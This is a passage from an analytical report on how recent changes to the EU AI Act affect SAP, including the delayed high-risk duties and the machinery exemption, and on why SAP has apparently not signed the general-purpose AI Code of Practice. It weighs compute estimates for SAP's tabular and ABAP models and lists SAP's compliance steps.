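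SAP gained a little on coherence. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems were permitted to use sensitive data to counter bias. The permission now also covers deployers and other AI systems and models, still under strict conditions, and providers can rely on it before the high-risk duties begin. SAP and the employers that use its software can therefore test a hiring feature for discrimination now, with a clearer legal basis. This removes one of the awkward overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, though SAP had not named that overlap in the register.

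Several other changes help SAP less. Companies now have to support their staff's AI knowledge rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, which slightly lowers the legal risk for SAP and its customers. The simplified documentation and lower fines are for small and mid-sized companies. Hiring software remains high-risk because the substance of the high-risk list that includes employment has not changed, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

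SAP's strongest demands, which concern the Data Act, have not been settled. In *Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction*, the software industry association BSA welcomed the Commission's proposals for more flexibility on cloud switching and better protection of trade secrets. Cloud switching is one of the two subjects SAP had singled out in February 2025. But those changes are in the other bill, which the Parliament and the member states have not finished negotiating.

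Some critics think the AI omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. That description is fair for SAP's hiring software, and White & Case likewise notes that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Busch had warned of a similar outcome, a pause followed by much the same law.

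The new law takes machines, and the AI safety components in them, out of the AI Act's high-risk regime. The Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the EU regulation on machinery, and these should apply by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation objected to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, and which keeps no record that could show why. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. Their worry is reasonable, although the high-risk duties for machines would not have begun before August 2027 under the old timetable, so the gap is a year if the Commission keeps to its schedule. The change matters far more to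 machine builders than to SAP.

### How much of this was SAP's doing

SAP's push probably had little effect on the delay. The Polish government had already drafted proposals for possibly stopping the clock on the AI Act, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service, and "Stop the Clock" came out before Klein and Busch gave their interview. France and Germany then backed simplification on the eve of the Commission's proposal, as Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reported from a summit in Berlin. When the package appeared, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it a response to "legitimate and long-standing demands" from business owners in its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025). The May 2026 appeal came too late to influence the dates much, since the final dates are those the Commission had proposed the previous November.

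Companies and trade bodies complained that the wider simplification drive was too slow and too complicated, while digital rights groups said it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

Ståhl and Romani trace the machinery exemption to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. No comparable evidence links SAP to a particular change in the AI Act. Its one distinctive request, a different division of duties between model makers, software companies and customers, is not in the new law. SAP may have argued for a delay in private meetings or inside its trade associations, which do not publish what each member wanted. It does help fund Bitkom, which publicly asked for a longer delay than the one SAP now benefits from.

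## SAP and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The Commission published the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for providers of GPAI models began. AI companies were deciding whether to sign it that month, while Klein and Busch were criticising EU rules in the press. SAP did not sign the code and does not appear to have made any public statement about it, so its reasons are unknown.

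### What the code does and who signed it

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter includes a form where providers record the information the Act requires about their models. The copyright chapter sets out practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. Both are open to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

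A provider signs the code by sending a form to the Commission, and it can leave chapters out. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets them, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. The Commission's AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine any provider that breaks the rules. A provider that has not signed must explain its own measures in detail, for example by comparing them with the code, and should expect more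 questions from the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Signing may lower a fine, but it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies.

SAP does not appear on the Commission's list of signatories in a copy dated 9 September 2026. The list has 21 names plus xAI, and includes IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow and the German company Aleph Alpha. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, but SAP was also missing from the list on 17 April 2026, so a delay is unlikely to explain its absence.

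Meta is not on the list either. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that Meta had announced it would not sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta makes large language models, so it had an obvious reason to consider the code, whereas SAP may have had no model to sign for.

### SAP as a user of other companies' models

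The code is for companies that provide models, and SAP mostly buys them. SAP's EU AI Cloud, which is for customers who want their data to stay in Europe, includes models from Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which have all signed the code, and from other companies. SAP benefits from the code without signing it, because these suppliers have committed to documenting their models for companies that build on them.

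SAP would not become a provider just by fine-tuning a supplier's model (training it further on SAP's own data). The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Few companies fine-tune on that scale. SAP could also become a provider if it built a product for the EU on a model whose maker had explicitly excluded use there. That was a real possibility for software companies after Meta decided in 2024 to withhold its multimodal models from the EU, but nothing suggests that SAP built such a product.

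Aleph Alpha was in a similar position to SAP but still planned to sign the code's transparency and copyright chapters, though not the one on safety. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the company had moved from developing frontier models to AI products for businesses, including fine-tuned versions of other companies' models. However, Aleph Alpha had more ties to the code than SAP did. It had built its own language models, and it said in *A Signature and a Stance* that it had helped to shape the text.

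So SAP's reliance on suppliers makes its absence unsurprising. It cannot be the whole explanation, because SAP also trains models of its own.

### Do SAP's own models count?

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a simpler test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

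The test has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the threshold amount of compute, while an unusually versatile model can count even if it fails the test. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

**SAP-RPT-1** predicts missing values in business tables, such as whether a customer will pay an invoice late. The user gives it complete rows along with rows that are missing one value, which the model fills in. In the model card for the current version, SAP-RPT-1.5, SAP (2026) states that the output comes from components that choose a category or calculate a number. The model can process words in a table but does not generate any, so it does not meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose AI model,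 whatever its size.

It was probably also far below the computing threshold, at least in its research version. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025), the SAP paper behind the design, describes a model with 172 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. SAP's researchers trained it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for 4 to 12 days, or at most 288 hours. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters, took 370,000 hours on such chips and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land. At the same rate per hour, SAP's model would have taken about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, around one two-hundredth of the threshold. The commercial version may be much bigger. SAP's head of AI, Walter Sun, called it a large model but declined to give its size, according to The Letter Two's *SAP Unveils RPT-1, a Tabular Model for Enterprise Business Predictions* (2025).

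SAP-RPT-1 seems closer to the Commission's examples of models that do not count as general-purpose, such as ones built to forecast the weather or play chess, than to a chatbot. All of its advertised tasks consist of filling in a missing value in a table. SAP's marketing complicates this slightly, because it advertises the model for "a wide range of enterprise tasks" without extra training, which is close to the Act's wording.

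SAP's model for ABAP, the company's own programming language, is a harder case because it generates code. An SAP employee who posts as ssohrabij wrote with colleagues that SAP had trained it on more than 300 million lines of ABAP and on documentation in ordinary language. In their tests, it solved 76 percent of programming tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4 solved just over half. SAP's model solved 84 percent when a second program checked the code's syntax as the model wrote it.

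SAP has not published how much computing the training took, but it can be roughly estimated. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. If a line of ABAP has about ten tokens, 300 million lines contain 3 billion. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on them once would then take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and fifty passes would reach only a tenth of the threshold. Training on the documentation would add an unknown amount.

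This estimate covers only SAP's own training. Alexander Rother, who heads product management for ABAP on SAP's cloud platform, told the SAP user group ASUG about "our own fine-tuned LLMs", which suggests that SAP started from an existing language model. In that case the one-third rule would apply, and SAP's share of the training was probably too small to make it a provider. However, SAP calls the version it now sells, SAP-ABAP-1, a foundation model built specifically for ABAP. If SAP trained that version from scratch on a lot of general text, the training could have passed the threshold. SAP could still argue that a model for one programming language is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

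Even less is known about SAP's "Domain Models", foundation models that it trains on its code, data and descriptions of business processes. Joule uses them when people ask about their company's data in ordinary language. The name may cover only the two models above. If it includes a large model that writes text, SAP would have a GPAI model after all.

Based on what SAP has published, its table model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and its ABAP model probably does too. The timing of their release also fits with SAP's absence from the first signatories. SAP (2026) lists SAP-RPT-1 and SAP-ABAP-1 among its new products for the last quarter of 2025, after the first companies had signed the code, although its programming assistant already included an earlier ABAP model. But companies can sign at any time, so timing alone does not explain why SAP still had not signed in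 September 2026.

### Was it a protest?

Klein had been criticising European technology rules for almost a year when the code came out, but SAP's absence from the signatories is less likely to have been a protest given that other critics signed. Google agreed to sign in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, while warning that the Act and the code "risk slowing" AI in Europe. Microsoft signed too, although CIO Dive quotes its vice president for European government affairs on rules that "would benefit from simplification". Mistral AI was among the first to sign, a few weeks after its chief executive had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter. SAP, which had not signed that letter, had less to object to than any of these companies because it needs good documentation of the models it buys.

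ServiceNow, an American competitor of SAP in business software, is the most useful comparison. It gave commercial reasons for signing the code. It said it already documented its models and took care over copyright, and that the code offered a recognised framework for presenting this work. It also expected customers to find it easier to show regulators and their boards that they were using AI responsibly.

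Most of ServiceNow's case for signing would also apply to SAP, which publishes a model card for SAP-RPT-1.5 and has customers who must satisfy auditors. But ServiceNow bases its case on its own models, though the company does not say how large they are or whether they meet the Commission's test. Signing would have suggested that SAP considered itself a provider of a GPAI model, with duties that the Commission can now enforce through fines. SAP would have had little to gain from giving that impression if it believed it had no such model.

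ServiceNow is also unusual among SAP's competitors in having signed the code. Salesforce and Workday, which sell business software to many of the same customers, are not on the list of signatories either. The most likely explanation for SAP's absence is therefore that it did not think it had a model that needed the code. This is a guess, which SAP could confirm or correct by saying how it classifies its models.

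### What SAP did commit to

SAP signed the AI Pact at its launch on 25 September 2024, Capacity reported. ServiceNow was not on the European Commission's list of signatories in July 2026, by which time more than 230 companies had signed. Signatories promise at least to adopt a strategy for governing their AI, identify systems that are likely to be high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. The pledges are not legally binding. More than half of the companies made further promises, such as on human oversight, but it is unclear whether SAP did.

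SAP's *EU AI Act Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (10 December 2025) describes the company's preparations for the AI Act to customers but does not mention the GPAI code. SAP had finished some of this work by then, but much of it was incomplete.

| Measure | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Signing the AI Pact | Done |
| Checking AI features for prohibited practices | Controls in place; SAP stops developing a new feature if it finds one |
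| Classifying AI features by risk | Started; SAP was still assessing features |
| Management system based on standards such as ISO 42001 | Under way |
| Entering systems in the EU database | To follow once the classification is complete |
| Telling customers which features are high-risk, and why | To follow |

The bans had applied since February 2025, so SAP's checks for prohibited practices were overdue if they were not in place by then. The classification was not legally late, because the high-risk duties were still at least eight months away. It is less impressive as an outcome of the AI Pact, because SAP had promised almost fifteen months earlier to identify its likely high-risk systems. SAP may have had a provisional list before it began the formal classification.

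ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. SAP wrote that it was introducing a system "based on" such standards, but did not claim in the FAQ to be certified. Even a certificate would be better evidence of the company's procedures than of whether a particular hiring feature meets the AI Act.

SAP also has internal AI rules, which go back to a set of principles from 2018. The current version of its AI ethics policy (SAP, 2026) took effect on 15 June 2026 and has ten principles, including fairness, human oversight and transparency. It covers both the AI that SAP builds and the AI it buys from suppliers. SAP considered the AI Act, among other texts, when revising it. The policy also makes customers "solely responsible" for using the systems lawfully and as intended, which is close to the division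 of responsibility SAP has asked for in Berlin.

The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026) says every planned use of AI must go through an impact assessment at the start of development, and high-risk uses need further approval. The assessment could catch a problem with a hiring feature before SAP has spent much money on it. But SAP wrote these rules and can change them, whereas the Commission monitors whether signatories follow the GPAI code.

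SAP has not signed the 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content either, according to the European Commission's list as updated on 18 November 2026. Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and even Meta have signed the part for providers. A lack of suitable models cannot explain why SAP has not signed, because the code also covers companies that provide generative AI systems, and SAP provides Joule.
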